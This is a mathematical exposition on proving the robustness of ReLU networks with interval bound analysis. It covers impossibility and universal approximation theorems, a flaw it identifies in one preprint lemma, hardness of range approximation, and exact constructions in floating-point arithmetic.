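The proof in the preprint adds up the slope changes of the neurons active at a point x. R(x) is the sum over those with positive N_i, and L(x) is the sum over those with negative N_i. Moving right can only increase R, and moving left can only increase L. The first lemma is that if a network classifies ⌈κ⌉ + 5 flips with outputs of exactly ±1, then L at the first flip or R at the last flip is larger than κ.

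Mirman and colleagues prove this by induction, adding two flips at a time. Suppose the row ends at a flip with output 1. The output then has to fall to -1 at the next flip and rise to 1 at the one after. Since flips are 2 apart, the slope is at most -1 somewhere on the way down and at least 1 somewhere on the way up, so the slope increases by at least 2.

Only neurons with positive output weights M_i can make the slope rise as x increases. Such a neuron adds a positive slope when it switches on if N_i is positive, or removes a negative slope when it switches off if N_i is negative. For these neurons, the difference R - L therefore grows by at least 2 for every two flips. A similar count for neurons with negative output weights uses the places where the slope falls. Adding the two counts and discarding the subtracted terms gives the lemma.

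The second lemma applies this result with κ = 2/a. For one of the flips, at a point x with label l, it states that

l [f(x - a) + f(x + a)] < a [R(x) + L(x) + R(x - a) + L(x + a)].

The left side is twice the centre of the output interval, counted as positive if it lies on the label's side. The right side is at most the interval's width, because a neuron active at x contributes at least a|M_i N_i| to the width and a neuron active throughout the box contributes 2a|M_i N_i|. The centre is therefore less than half the width from zero, so interval analysis cannot confirm the label.

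The printed derivation of the second lemma mistakenly ends with L(x - a) + R(x + a) instead of the lemma's R(x - a) + L(x + a), which can be much smaller. A neuron that is active only to the left of a kink just before the first flip counts towards L(x - a) but not towards L(x + a). Giving this neuron a large weight can make the lemma's inequality false at the first flip without changing the output at any flip. The derivation also covers only the two end flips, so it does not prove the lemma. The theorem is still true and can be proved by a different argument.

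### A shorter proof and a lower limit

The following proof is not in the preprint. It adds up slope changes in the same way, but bounds the interval output directly and gives a lower limit on the number of flips.

**The cost at one flip.** Take a flip x with label +1 and output 1. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the interval lower bound uses the neuron's smallest value on the box. This is below its value at x by min(ReLU(N_i x + b_i), a|N_i|). For a neuron with a negative output weight, the lower bound uses its largest value, which exceeds its value at x by at least the same amount. The lower bound on the output is therefore at most

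1 - Σ |M_i| min(ReLU(N_i x + b_i), a|N_i|).

If interval analysis confirms the label, this expression is positive, so the sum is less than 1. For a flip with label -1, the same argument applied to -f gives the same condition.

Between neighbouring flips the output changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so its average slope alternates between 1 and -1. The stretch from the second flip to the second-to-last contains k - 3 gaps, so the output changes direction k - 4 times there, and the slope changes by at least 2 each time. The neurons with kinks strictly inside this stretch must therefore have absolute slope changes that add up to at least 2(k - 4).

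**The cost at the ends.** Each of these neurons is active either at the last flip or at the first. Its kink is more than 2 away from that flip, so the neuron is active throughout the flip's box and contributes a|M_i N_i| to the sum there. Together, the sums at the two ends are at least 2a(k - 4), so one of them is at least a(k - 4). Since that sum must be less than 1, it follows that

k < 4 + 1/a.

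| Radius a | Smallest number of flips excluded by the preprint's theorem | Smallest number excluded by the shorter proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 6 |

The shorter proof also rules out every number of flips that the preprint's theorem excludes, so the result holds despite the mistake in the second lemma. For small radii, the new limit is about half the old one.

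At radius 0.1 there is little room left for improvement, because a network with ten neurons meets both conditions for 11 flips. Let t = x - 12, so that the middle flip is at t = 0, and take

1 - ReLU(t) + 2 ReLU(t - 2) - 2 ReLU(t - 4) + 2 ReLU(t - 6) - 2 ReLU(t - 8),

plus the same five ReLU terms with t replaced by -t. The output runs in straight lines between 1 and -1 and has the right value at every flip. Neurons that bend the right half of the function are active only on the right, and their mirror images only on the left, so neither end of the row has to bear the slope changes of the whole row. At the last flip, t = 10, five neurons are active with slope changes adding up to 9. The half-width on a box of radius 0.1 is 0.9, and the interval is [-1.9, -0.1]. At t = 8 it is [0.1, 1.7], and the other flips leave more room. The largest possible number of flips at this radius is thus 11, 12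 or 13.

### Networks with growing margins

Both proofs assume that the output is exactly ±1. The imprecision at the ends of the row grows with the number of flips, while the margin there has to stay at 1. If only the sign of the output matters, the margin can grow too, and the limit no longer applies.

At radius 0.9, consider the network

f(x) = -1 + 10 ReLU(x - 2.9) - 200 ReLU(x - 4.9) + 3800 ReLU(x - 6.9).

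| Flip | Label | Output at the flip | True range on the box | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -1 | -1 | {-1} | {-1} |
| 4 | +1 | 10 | [1, 19] | [1, 19] |
| 6 | -1 | -190 | [-361, -19] | [-379, -1] |
| 8 | +1 | 3610 | [361, 6859] | [1, 7219] |

Interval analysis confirms all four labels. The bounds get looser along the row, and at the last flip they are too wide by 360 on each side. But the true output there is at least 361, so the lower bound is still positive.

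Each neuron's kink is at the right edge of one flip's box. The neuron is off on that box and every box to its left, so adding it doesn't change the bounds there. On the next box, its output before weighting is between 2 - 2a and 2. Since 2 - 2a is above zero, a large enough weight outweighs everything the earlier neurons contribute, including their imprecision.

This gives a rule for any number of flips and any radius a below 1. The network starts with the constant -1 and adds a neuron after each flip, with its kink at the right edge of that flip's box. The output weights alternate in sign, and each is chosen so that the nearer interval bound on the next box is exactly 1 away from zero. The first weight has magnitude 1/(1 - a), the second has magnitude 2/(1 - a)², and each later weight is (1 + a)/(1 - a) times as large as the one before it. At radius 0.9 this factor is 19, and the fifth flip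 needs a weight of magnitude 72,200.

A row of k flips needs only k - 1 neurons, but the weights grow exponentially with k. Ten flips at radius 0.9 require a weight of about 180 billion. Starting from the middle of the row keeps the weights much smaller. The constant then supplies the label of the middle flip, one set of neurons handles the flips to its right, and a mirrored set handles those to its left. Neither set is active on the other side, so the weights go through about half as many growth steps.

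The next table gives the largest weight needed for the smallest number of flips that the preprint's theorem excludes. In both constructions the smallest margin is 1 and the input weights are 1 or -1.

| Radius a | Flips | Largest weight, starting at one end | Largest weight, starting in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | about 204 | about 18 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5,832 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 495,219,800 | 72,200 |

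At radius 0.1 the weights are of ordinary size, so a modest network can certify labels with 25 flips. At radius 0.9 the weights are large even for eight flips. Splitting a weight between the two layers makes the numbers smaller (a weight of 72,200 becomes two of about 269), but the change in slope stays the same.

A cleverer choice of neurons cannot avoid exponential growth altogether. Suppose a network with one hidden layer certifies the labels of a long row at radius a, and let m_j be the margin at flip j, counting outwards from the middle flip, j = 0. The average slope between two neighbours is now half the sum of their margins, so the slope swings by at least m_j around flip j. Applying the shorter proof to the stretch from flip -n to flip n gives

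m_{-n} + m_n > a (m_{-(n-2)} + ... + m_{n-2}).

The two end margins add up to more than *a* times the sum of the margins well inside the stretch. Extending the stretch by two flips at each end therefore multiplies the sum of its margins by more than 1 + *a*. So for any fixed radius, the largest margin in a row, relative to the margin in the middle, grows exponentially with the row's length.

### Classification and approximation

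According to the preprint's abstract, for any radius α below 1, there is a set of O(1/α) points that no network with one hidden layer can be proven to classify robustly. This is false under the usual rule that the sign of the output decides the label. Networks with growing margins are counterexamples for every row of flips and every radius below 1. The theorem in the body is correct because its definition requires outputs of exactly ±1, a condition the abstract omits.

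Outputs of exactly ±1 are more than the result needs, though. If the largest margin in the row is at most C times the smallest, the shorter proof still works. Let m be the smallest margin. One end then needs a margin above am(k - 4), and no margin exceeds Cm, so

k < 4 + C/a.

Setting C = 1 gives the earlier limit. If C can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit. The theorem therefore applies to networks whose outputs must stay within a fixed range of sizes. This is a natural requirement when a network has to approximate a given function, but an extra requirement when it only has to classify.

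A network with one hidden layer can exactly compute the function that alternates between -1 and 1 at seven flips, with straight lines between them. But no network with one hidden layer, however many neurons it has, has interval bounds within 0.1 of this function's true range on every box. If one did, its margins at the flips would lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so C would be at most 11/9. On boxes of radius 0.5 the function stays at least 0.5 from zero, so the interval bounds would stay at least 0.4 from zero and confirm every label. With C = 11/9 and a = 0.5, k would then have to be below 6.5, but here k is 7.

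The abstract of Maximilian Baader's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), states that ReLU networks with a single hidden layer are not universal approximators when analysed with interval bounds. It does not present this result as a limit on classification, and its wording fits the mathematics better than that of the 2021 abstract.

The theorem appears to be missing from the 2022 journal version by Mirman and colleagues, since the abstract does not include it. In reviewing earlier work for their 2023 paper on convex relaxations, Baader and colleagues credit the journal version only with the result on non-invertible functions.

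A second hidden layer removes the need for growing margins. Baader and colleagues use two ReLUs in sequence to build a step whose interval bounds are exact. For a step that rises from 0 to 2 in the gap between two neighbouring boxes of radius a, starting at the point s, their formula becomes

2 - ReLU(2 - ReLU(x - s)/(1 - a)).

To the left of the gap, the inner ReLU outputs 0 and the step is exactly 0. To the right, the inner ReLU's output is large and its interval is wide, but the outer ReLU's input is always zero or less, so it outputs exactly 0 and the step is exactly 2. The outer ReLU removes the interval width that a single hidden layer would pass on to every later box.

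A network can start from -1 and alternately add and subtract one such step per gap. Its interval output on every flip's box is then exactly the label, and it meets both of Mirman and colleagues' conditions for any number of flips. At radius 0.9, no weight needs to exceed 10, however long the row is.

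## Networks that interval analysis can certify almost exactly

The approximation theorem that Baader and two colleagues proved in 2019 also relies on pieces like the two-layer steps above. The same three researchers published the impossibility theorems two years later.

Let f be a continuous function on a compact set of inputs, and let d be any positive number. The theorem states that there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in that set, the interval lower bound of n is within d of the minimum of f on B, and the upper bound is within d of the maximum.

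The same network has to do this for every box. On a box that is a single point, the bounds equal the network's output, so the theorem includes the classical result that a network can come within d of f at every input. The classical result doesn't imply the theorem, because a network whose outputs are within d of f can still have very loose bounds.

The bounds are sound for n but not for f, because they may leave out values of f near the ends of its range. Interval analysis therefore proves properties only of n.

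### Slicing the function into levels

The proof builds n explicitly. It first cuts the range of f into N levels of height h = d/2, starting at the minimum of f, with boundaries ξ_0, ξ_1, ..., ξ_N. Slice k is the part of f between ξ_k and ξ_{k+1}. It is 0 where f is below ξ_k, f - ξ_k where f is between the two boundaries, and h where f is above ξ_{k+1}. Adding all the slices to ξ_0 gives f.

A small network n_k with outputs between 0 and 1 stands in for each slice, and the full network is

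n = ξ_0 + h (n_0 + n_1 + ... + n_{N-1}).

Each n_k has to meet three conditions under interval analysis:

- its bounds never leave [0, 1];
- they are exactly 1 on every box where f is at least ξ_{k+2} throughout;
- they are exactly 0 on every box where f is at most ξ_{k-1} throughout.

These conditions leave one slice of slack above and below slice k and are enough to prove the theorem. Suppose the smallest value of f on a box B lies between ξ_p and ξ_{p+1}. Every slice up to p - 2 then returns exactly 1, and the others return at least 0, so the lower bound is at least ξ_{p-1}. This is at most two slices, or d, below the true minimum.

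The lower bound can't be far above the minimum of f on B either. It is at most the network's output at the point of B where f is smallest. At that point every slice from number p + 2 upwards returns 0, so the output is at most ξ_{p+2}, which is again within two slices of the minimum. The upper bound follows by a symmetric argument.

At most two slices cause error at each end of the output interval, however many slices there are. The slices in the middle of f's range on B return wide intervals, but this adds no error because f passes through those levels on B.

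### Bumps on a grid

To build n_k, Baader and colleagues lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most h within one grid step. Such a grid exists because a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. For every box on which f is at least ξ_{k+2}, they take the smallest box that contains it and has its corners on the grid. There are finitely many of these grid boxes, and f is at least ξ_{k+1} on each.

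Each grid box has a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 within one grid step of it. The network n_k sums the bumps and caps the total at 1.

The construction uses bumps for grid boxes of every size and shape. Ordinary approximation proofs need bumps only for the individual grid cells, but that would fail here. If an input box B covers parts of two neighbouring cells, each cell's bump ranges over [0, 1] on B. Interval analysis adds the two lower bounds and gets a lower bound of 0, even if the sum is at least 1 at every point of B. A separate bump for the two cells together returns exactly 1 on B. The other bumps add nothing negative, so the lower bound on the sum is at least 1, and the cut-off makes the result exactly 1.

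### Clipping and the minimum

A box with m coordinates has 2m faces, and a point lies in the box if it is on the inner side of all of them. For each face, the bump has a ramp that equals 1 at the face and falls steeply outside it. On the inner side the ramp would keep rising, so the network clips it at 1 with

1 - ReLU(1 - t),

which equals t up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Its interval bounds are exact because it uses t only once. The bump is the minimum of the 2m clipped ramps, passed through a final ReLU that replaces negative values with 0.

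The minimum of two numbers is half of their sum less half of their distance, which a ReLU network can compute as

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) - ReLU(-x - y) - ReLU(x - y) - ReLU(y - x)].

For more than two numbers, the network takes minimums in pairs, then minimums of the results, as in a knockout tournament.

Interval analysis is not exact for this sub-network. If x and y both range over [0, 1], it returns [-1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. This does not matter for an input box inside the grid box, because every clipped ramp is exactly 1 there and the intervals have zero width. Elsewhere, lower bounds that are too low are harmless because the final ReLU raises them to 0.

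Upper bounds that are too high could be a problem outside the grid box, where the bump must be exactly 0. Suppose one ramp is at most t and the others are at most 1. Interval analysis may then give the minimum of two ramps an upper bound as high as (1 + t)/2, which is only half as far below 1 as t is. Each further round of the tournament can halve the distance again. Baader and colleagues therefore make the ramps steep enough to compensate. One grid step outside the face, a ramp has fallen to 1 - ℓ, where ℓ is a power of two between 4m and 8m. The upper bound is then still at most 0 after all the rounds, so the final ReLU outputs exactly 0.

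### The tent function in eight slices

For f(x) = 1 - |x| on [-2, 2] with an allowed error of d = 0.5, the function ranges from -1 to 1, so there are eight slices of height 0.25. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so a grid spacing of 0.25 is small enough. With one input, ℓ is 4, and the ramps have slope 4/0.25 = 16. In each slice, the largest grid interval contains all the others, so only its bump is needed.

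The table shows what interval analysis returns for each slice on the box [-0.4, 0.4].

| Slice | Levels | Bump equals 1 on | Interval output of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 to -0.75 | [-1.5, 1.5] | 1 |
| 1 | -0.75 to -0.5 | [-1.25, 1.25] | 1 |
| 2 | -0.5 to -0.25 | [-1, 1] | 1 |
| 3 | -0.25 to 0 | [-0.75, 0.75] | 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.25 | [-0.5, 0.5] | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | [-0.25, 0.25] | [0, 1] |
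| 6 | 0.5 to 0.75 | the point 0 | [0, 1] |
| 7 | 0.75 to 1 | nowhere | 0 |

In slice 5, for example, both clipped ramps range over [-1.4, 1]. The minimum sub-network returns [-3.8, 1], although its true lowest value is -1.4, and the final ReLU turns this into [0, 1]. Adding up the slices gives

-1 + 0.25 × [5, 7] = [0.25, 0.75].

The true range of f is [0.6, 1], so the lower bound is off by 0.35 and the upper bound by 0.25. Both errors are within 0.5, and interval analysis confirms that the output is positive. The interval bounds are also the exact range of n on this box, so all of the error comes from n approximating the smooth slope of f by a staircase with steep steps.

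The network n is not monotone, so by the impossibility theorem some box must have inexact bounds. One such box is [-0.53, 0.53], whose ends lie on the sides of the bump in slice 4. Both ramps there range over [0.52, 1], and interval analysis gives the bump a lower bound of 0.04 instead of 0.52. The construction confines this imprecision to boxes that end on the narrow sides of a bump, and a slice of height 0.25 contributes at most 0.25 to the imprecision.

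The provable radius of n at 0 is 0.53125, not much better than the 0.5 of the two-neuron tent network. It grows as d shrinks:

| Allowed error d | Slices | Neurons in the bumps | Robust radius of n at 0 | Provable radius of n at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 49 | 0.5625 | 0.53125 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 133 | 0.825 | 0.8125 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 1,393 | 0.9825 | 0.98125 |

For these networks the provable radius is 1 - 15d/16. Around -2 and 2, interval analysis confirms the label -1 at every radius below 1.

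Baader and colleagues illustrate their proof with the function f(x) = -x³ + 3x on [-2, 2], cut into five slices, which makes d equal to 1.6. On [-1, 1], f ranges over [-2, 2], but the interval bounds of their network are [-2, 1.2]. The upper bound is one slice too low because the top slice has no bumps. It would have one only if f rose a full slice above its maximum.

### Other activation functions

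Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem from ReLU to a class of activation functions they call squashable. A function t is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at one finite value on the far left and a higher one on the far right. It is also squashable if one can build such a function from constants and repeated applications of t, using addition and scaling.

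The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent level off in both directions. ReLU grows without limit, but ReLU(1 - ReLU(-x)) is 0 up to x = -1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The same formula, t(1 - t(-x)), also levels off in both directions when t is softplus, ELU or a smoothed version of ReLU. The identity function is not squashable, because every network built from it is affine.

The proof uses such a function t as a switch, shifted and scaled so that it levels off at 0 and 1. Beyond some distance D from zero, t is within a small tolerance θ of these limits. Multiplying the input by μ = 2D/ε narrows the transition to width ε, the grid spacing. For the sigmoid with θ = 0.01, D is about 4.6, so a grid spacing of 0.1 requires a μ of about 92.

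A steep t keeps interval errors small because it never decreases and stays within [0, 1]. If a box lies entirely on one side of the strip, the output interval is narrower than θ, however wide the box is. If the box overlaps the strip, the output interval can be up to 1 wide. The output interval of a plain ReLU neuron keeps growing with the box, without limit.

The difference of two switches marks an interval [a, b]:

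t(μ(x + ε/2 - a)) - t(μ(x - ε/2 - b)).

Its interval bounds lie between 1 - 2θ and 1 on boxes inside [a, b], and between -θ and θ on boxes at least ε away from [a, b]. To the right of b, both switches are on, and subtracting one from the other gives an error of at most θ in either direction.

Wang and colleagues handle a box in m dimensions without using the minimum. They subtract 1 - 2θ from each coordinate's marker, add the results and apply one more switch. If every coordinate is inside, the sum is positive. If one coordinate is well outside, its term is close to -1 and the others add at most 2θ each, so the sum is below -1/2 for small enough θ. The last switch outputs a value near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

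This takes 2m + 1 activations in two layers. With ReLU each switch costs two neurons, which makes 4m + 2 neurons in four layers. By Wang and colleagues' count, a bump in the earlier construction takes 10m - 3 neurons and 3 + log₂ m layers. (Baader and colleagues' own formula comes to 6m - 1, but it counts two neurons for each pairwise minimum, which needs four.)

A further switch combines the markers within each slice. The full network therefore has three layers of switches, or six layers of ReLUs, regardless of the dimension and the accuracy. Mirman and colleagues credit the paper with a result for two hidden layers, which is the depth of a single marker. The slices have height d/3 instead of d/2 because the switches never quite reach 0 or 1, and their small errors can add up to one more slice.

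### How large the networks get

Baader and colleagues left the size of their networks to later work, and Wang and colleagues describe both constructions as exponential in the size of the function's domain. The growth comes from the number of grid boxes. If each of the m inputs ranges over [0, 1] and the grid spacing is 0.1, each coordinate has 55 intervals with ends on the grid, so there are 55^m grid boxes.

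The second construction needs a grid spacing of about 0.1 for an error of 0.3 if f changes no faster than its inputs do. That spacing gives 55 boxes for one input, 3,025 for two, about 2.5 × 10^17 for ten and about 10^1364 for a digit image with 784 pixels. Halving the error doubles the number of slices and multiplies the number of grid boxes by nearly 4^m, where m is the number of inputs.

These counts are upper limits. A slice needs bumps only where f is high enough, and a bump for a large grid box makes those for the smaller boxes inside it unnecessary, which is why the tent function needed one bump per slice. In several dimensions, the region where f exceeds a given level can have a curved boundary, and covering all the boxes inside it can take very many overlapping grid boxes.

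The weights depend on the activation function. In the second construction, θ must be at most 1/(4N), where N is the number of grid boxes, because the markers' small errors add up. The sigmoid approaches its limits exponentially fast, so even 10^1364 grid boxes need a D of only about 3,100. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), approaches its limits so slowly that D would have to be about 2N. The ReLU switch reaches its limits exactly, so D = 1 is always enough.

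### The difficulty of building such networks

A better construction might avoid the exponential size. Wang and colleagues asked whether any efficient procedure can turn a given function into a network whose interval bounds are this close to the function's true range. They took the function to be a neural network f with inputs in [0, 1]^m and outputs in [0, 1]. They studied an easier task, which they call range approximation, where the goal is to estimate the minimum and maximum of f over all of [0, 1]^m, each to within d.

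If d is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both numbers is always good enough. For any smaller d, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. A problem is in NP if its "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs, and in coNP if its "no" answers do.

The proof translates logical formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of k clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three literals be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses is a standard NP-hard problem. The network has one input per variable and uses three kinds of steep switch:

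- The first gives each literal a score of at least 0.5 if its value is 0.7 or more, and a score between -0.2 and -0.1 if its value is 0.6 or less. A clause with a true literal then scores at least 0.5 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.1, and a clause without one scores below zero.
- The second turns a clause score of at least 0.1 into a number between 1/(2k) and 1/k, and a score of zero or less into -1 or lower. The sum over all k clauses is at least 1/2 if every clause holds and negative if any clause fails.
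- The third turns a sum of at least 1/2 into an output above 1/2 + d, and a sum of zero or less into an output below 1/2 - d.

Whenever the output exceeds 1/2 - d, even on inputs strictly between 0 and 1, rounding each input to 1 if it is at least 0.6 and to 0 otherwise gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. The largest output is therefore above 1/2 + d if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 - d if it is not. Knowing the largest output to within d is enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. A similar translation of formulas that are true under every assignment gives the coNP-hardness.

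Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the difficulty. If the network runs in polynomial time and its inputs have finite precision, range approximation lies in a class that they call Δ₂ and define as Σ₂ ∩ Π₂. This class contains the problems that can be stated both as "there is ... such that for all ..." and as "for all ... there is ...". They call range approximation "Δ₂-intermediate", meaning that it is at least as hard as NP and coNP and no harder than Δ₂. If coNP is not contained in NP, as is commonly assumed, the problem is strictly harder than any NP-complete problem.

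The extra difficulty is slight, though, because a solver for NP problems could be used to approximate the range by binary search. The first check is whether any input gives an output above 1/2, the next is whether any gives one above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. For a fixed d, approximating each end of the range takes a fixed number of checks.

The 2022 conference abstract of *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* states that no efficient construction exists "no matter what abstract domain or computational tools we consider". An abstract domain is the family of shapes, such as boxes, that an analysis uses to enclose the possible values. If a procedure could convert any network f into a network whose computed bounds are within d of the true range of f on every box, then running the analysis once on the new network, over the box [0, 1]^m, would solve range approximation for f. This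 argument does not depend on the bounds being intervals.

The result depends on the analysis being fast. An exact solver gives perfect bounds on f without any conversion, but takes exponential time on the hardest networks. Unless P = NP, the conversion and the analysis can't both take polynomial time. The result concerns the time needed to find the new network, and does not by itself show that the new network has to be large.

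Verification can be hard even for networks with one input. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with a single input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer, and that approximating the smallest output of these networks to within some constant is NP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a similar hardness result for approximating the worst-case output of width-4 networks to within any additive error below 1/4. Bournez and colleagues encode the truth values of all the variables in a formula as base-4 digits of the input. Reading these digits takes many layers, whose combined slope grows exponentially with the size of the formula. A grid fine enough that the function changes little between neighboring points would therefore need exponentially many points, even in one dimension.

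*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that exact verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a lower bound on the time needed to approximate the maximum of such a network to within any constant factor. The exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long 3-SAT takes.

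### Certifying a finite list of points

If a classifier is robust with radius r at every point on a finite list, one can construct a network that interval analysis proves robust with the same radius at those points. Boxes of radius r around points with different labels cannot overlap, so the network can be built by putting a bump on the box of each positive point, adding up the bumps and subtracting 1/2. If the bumps' ramps are steep enough to fit within the smallest gap between a positive and a negative box, interval analysis returns at least 1/2 on every positive box and exactly -1/2 on every negative one. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that it is hard to construct a provably robust network even when starting from a robust one is therefore too strong for a finite list of data points.

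This network is quick to write down and uses 10m - 3 neurons per positive point, or 7,837 for a digit image with m = 784 pixels. It is useless as a classifier because it labels nearly every new image -1. The hardness result applies to networks that must follow f on all boxes, including boxes where f's behavior is not known in advance.

### Small errors and zero error

Mirman and colleagues remark that the approximation theorems contradict the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy that people observe in practice. The approximation theorems are consistent with the impossibility theorems because they hold for any positive error d, but not for d = 0.

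For most specifications, interval bounds with a small enough error d certify as much as exact bounds. Suppose a continuous classifier f gives the right labels on finitely many boxes and is nonzero everywhere on them. Because the boxes together form a compact set, |f| has a positive minimum γ on them, which is the classifier's worst margin. A network whose interval bounds are within d < γ of the true range of f then has bounds on the correct side of zero on every box. Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem, with the condition that no input in any box lies exactly on the decision boundary.

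With more than two classes, the scores must be transformed first, because interval analysis bounds each score separately without tracking which is largest. Wang and colleagues keep the winning class's score and set the others to zero. They describe the result as continuous, but it can jump where two classes tie. The jump disappears if each class is instead given the amount by which its score exceeds the highest of the others, or zero if it does not. On a box where one class always wins, that class then has a positive value and all the others are exactly zero. Any d below half of the smallest winning value is then small enough.

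Complete provability for the points -2, 0 and 2 requires certifying infinitely many boxes. For f(x) = 1 - |x|, the margin on the box of radius r around 0 is 1 - r. This approaches 0 as r approaches 1, so no positive d is below every margin. The networks in the table above therefore fail at radii of 1 - 15d/16 and above.

Baader and colleagues conclude from their theorem that for any trained network there is another that is as accurate, and as certifiable with intervals as the first is with an exact verifier. This holds for a test set at a fixed radius, provided the first network's output is never exactly zero on the boxes that the exact verifier confirms. It fails for the tent network if the second network must be as certifiable at every radius below 1.

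How small d must be also depends on which classifier the network imitates. At radius 0.9, the tent function has a margin of only 0.1 around 0, so d must be below 0.1. The earlier flat-topped function with c = 0.9 has a margin of 1 on the same boxes, so any d below 1 is small enough. The need for a positive d comes from working with real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error can be exactly zero for the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent.

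## Whether the limit holds in floating-point arithmetic

The theorems so far assume exact real arithmetic. Computers run networks on floating-point numbers, or floats, each a whole number of limited length times a power of two. There are finitely many floats, and the gaps between them are wider at larger magnitudes. In float32, the common 32-bit format, the neighbours of 1 are 1 - 2^-24 and 1 + 2^-23. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest float. If two floats are equally near, it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

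### The last radius before the boundary

For the points -2, 0 and 2, complete provability requires interval analysis to confirm the labels at every radius below 1. If all inputs are float32 numbers, the largest such radius is 1 - 2^-24, and confirming the labels at that radius is enough.

The flat-topped network from the three-point proof passes if c equals this last radius:

f(x) = 1 - 2^24 [ReLU(x - c) + ReLU(-x - c)].

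On any box of floats strictly between -1 and 1, both neurons output 0 and both bounds on f are exactly 1. In a box around 2, the smallest possible input is 1 + 2^-23. The first neuron outputs 3 × 2^-24 there, so the upper bound on f is -2. The same holds around -2 with the neurons swapped. Two neurons with output weights of about 16.8 million are therefore enough for complete provability in float32.

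The impossibility proof, applied to this network over the real numbers, gives a box of radius 1 - 2^-25. That radius is halfway between 1 and the largest float32 number below 1, so no float32 input reaches the edge of the box. Float64 inputs can reach it, and the failure occurs again. At radius 1 - 2^-26, the true minimum is 0.25, but the interval lower bound is -0.5.

The practical gain is tiny, because the three-point theorem never excluded a single radius such as 1 - 2^-24.

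### Exact bounds on every box

The two-neuron network still has loose bounds on some boxes. On [-1, 1], its outputs range over [0, 1], but interval analysis returns [-1, 1]. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any function f of d real inputs, continuous or not, there is a network whose interval bounds on every box of floats in [-1, 1]^d equal the smallest and largest values of f on that box, rounded to floats. Over the real numbers, no ReLU network has exact bounds on every box for any continuous function of one input that rises and then falls.

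The theorem covers activations such as ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh in float16, bfloat16, float32 and float64, provided the computer returns the float nearest to the activation's true value. For ReLU, it also covers two common 8-bit formats.

The constructions over the real numbers do not carry over directly to floating-point arithmetic, because some of their constants can exceed the largest float and rounding breaks the sub-network that computes the minimum of two numbers. For x = 1 and y = 2^-25, float32 rounds both x + y and x - y to 1, so the sub-network returns 0 instead of 2^-25.

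### Steps made by rounding

Over the real numbers, the sloping sides of the bumps cause imprecision. In floating-point arithmetic, no input lies between two adjacent floats, so a step can rise between them without a slope.

Hwang and colleagues build such steps from rounding errors. Their method works even with the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged, so that in real arithmetic the network can compute only affine functions.

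Let ω be the smallest positive float, which is 2^-149 in float32. The basic operation adds ω to a number and halves the result. Numbers close to zero are whole multiples of ω, so halving often requires rounding. The table shows what happens to six inputs, all in multiples of ω.

| Input | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -8 | -4 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
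| -3 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After fewer than 300 rounds, every float32 number becomes 0, ω or 2ω. According to the published proof, all positive numbers end at ω, but 2ω does not change. The last step in the table corrects this by adding 2ω, halving the result and subtracting ω. Every positive float then ends at ω and every other float at 0. Multiplying by large powers of two turns ω into 1. Subtracting a float z at the start moves the jump from 0 to 1 to z.

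This chain uses its input only once and each of its operations is non-decreasing, so interval analysis is exact. It returns 0 on boxes at or below z, 1 on boxes above z, and [0, 1] on boxes that contain both kinds of input.

For other activations, Hwang and colleagues choose a float η at which the activation's value differs from its value at the next float. They alternate the activation with affine layers that shrink distances, until rounding maps all inputs up to η to one number and all inputs above η to another. Another layer and activation then map these two numbers to 0 and a fixed nonzero constant, which is used in place of 1.

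### From steps to arbitrary functions

To mark an interval [a, b], the network adds two steps, one that is on when x ≥ a and one that is on when x ≤ b, and then applies a third step that is on only when both are on. If an input box extends beyond [a, b] on both sides, interval analysis gives the sum a lower bound of 0 because it bounds the two steps independently. The true minimum is 1, since at least one of them is on at every input. The third step maps both 0 and 1 to 0, so the error does not affect the output bounds. A marker for a box in several dimensions works the same way, with a final step that is on only when every coordinate's marker is on.

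For any set S of inputs, the network adds the markers of all boxes contained in S, then applies a step function that outputs 1 for any positive total. If an input box lies inside S, its marker is fully on, so interval analysis returns exactly 1. The sum can have very many terms, but rounding keeps it from overflowing. In float32, for example, repeatedly adding 1 to a total stops increasing it at 2^24.

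The last stage uses slices much like those used over the real numbers. Suppose f is never negative. Let z_1, z_2 and so on be the positive floats in increasing order, and let S_i be the set of inputs where the rounded f is at least z_i. The network adds the markers of these sets, with weights close to the gaps between successive floats. The weights are chosen so that each running total rounds exactly to the next float.

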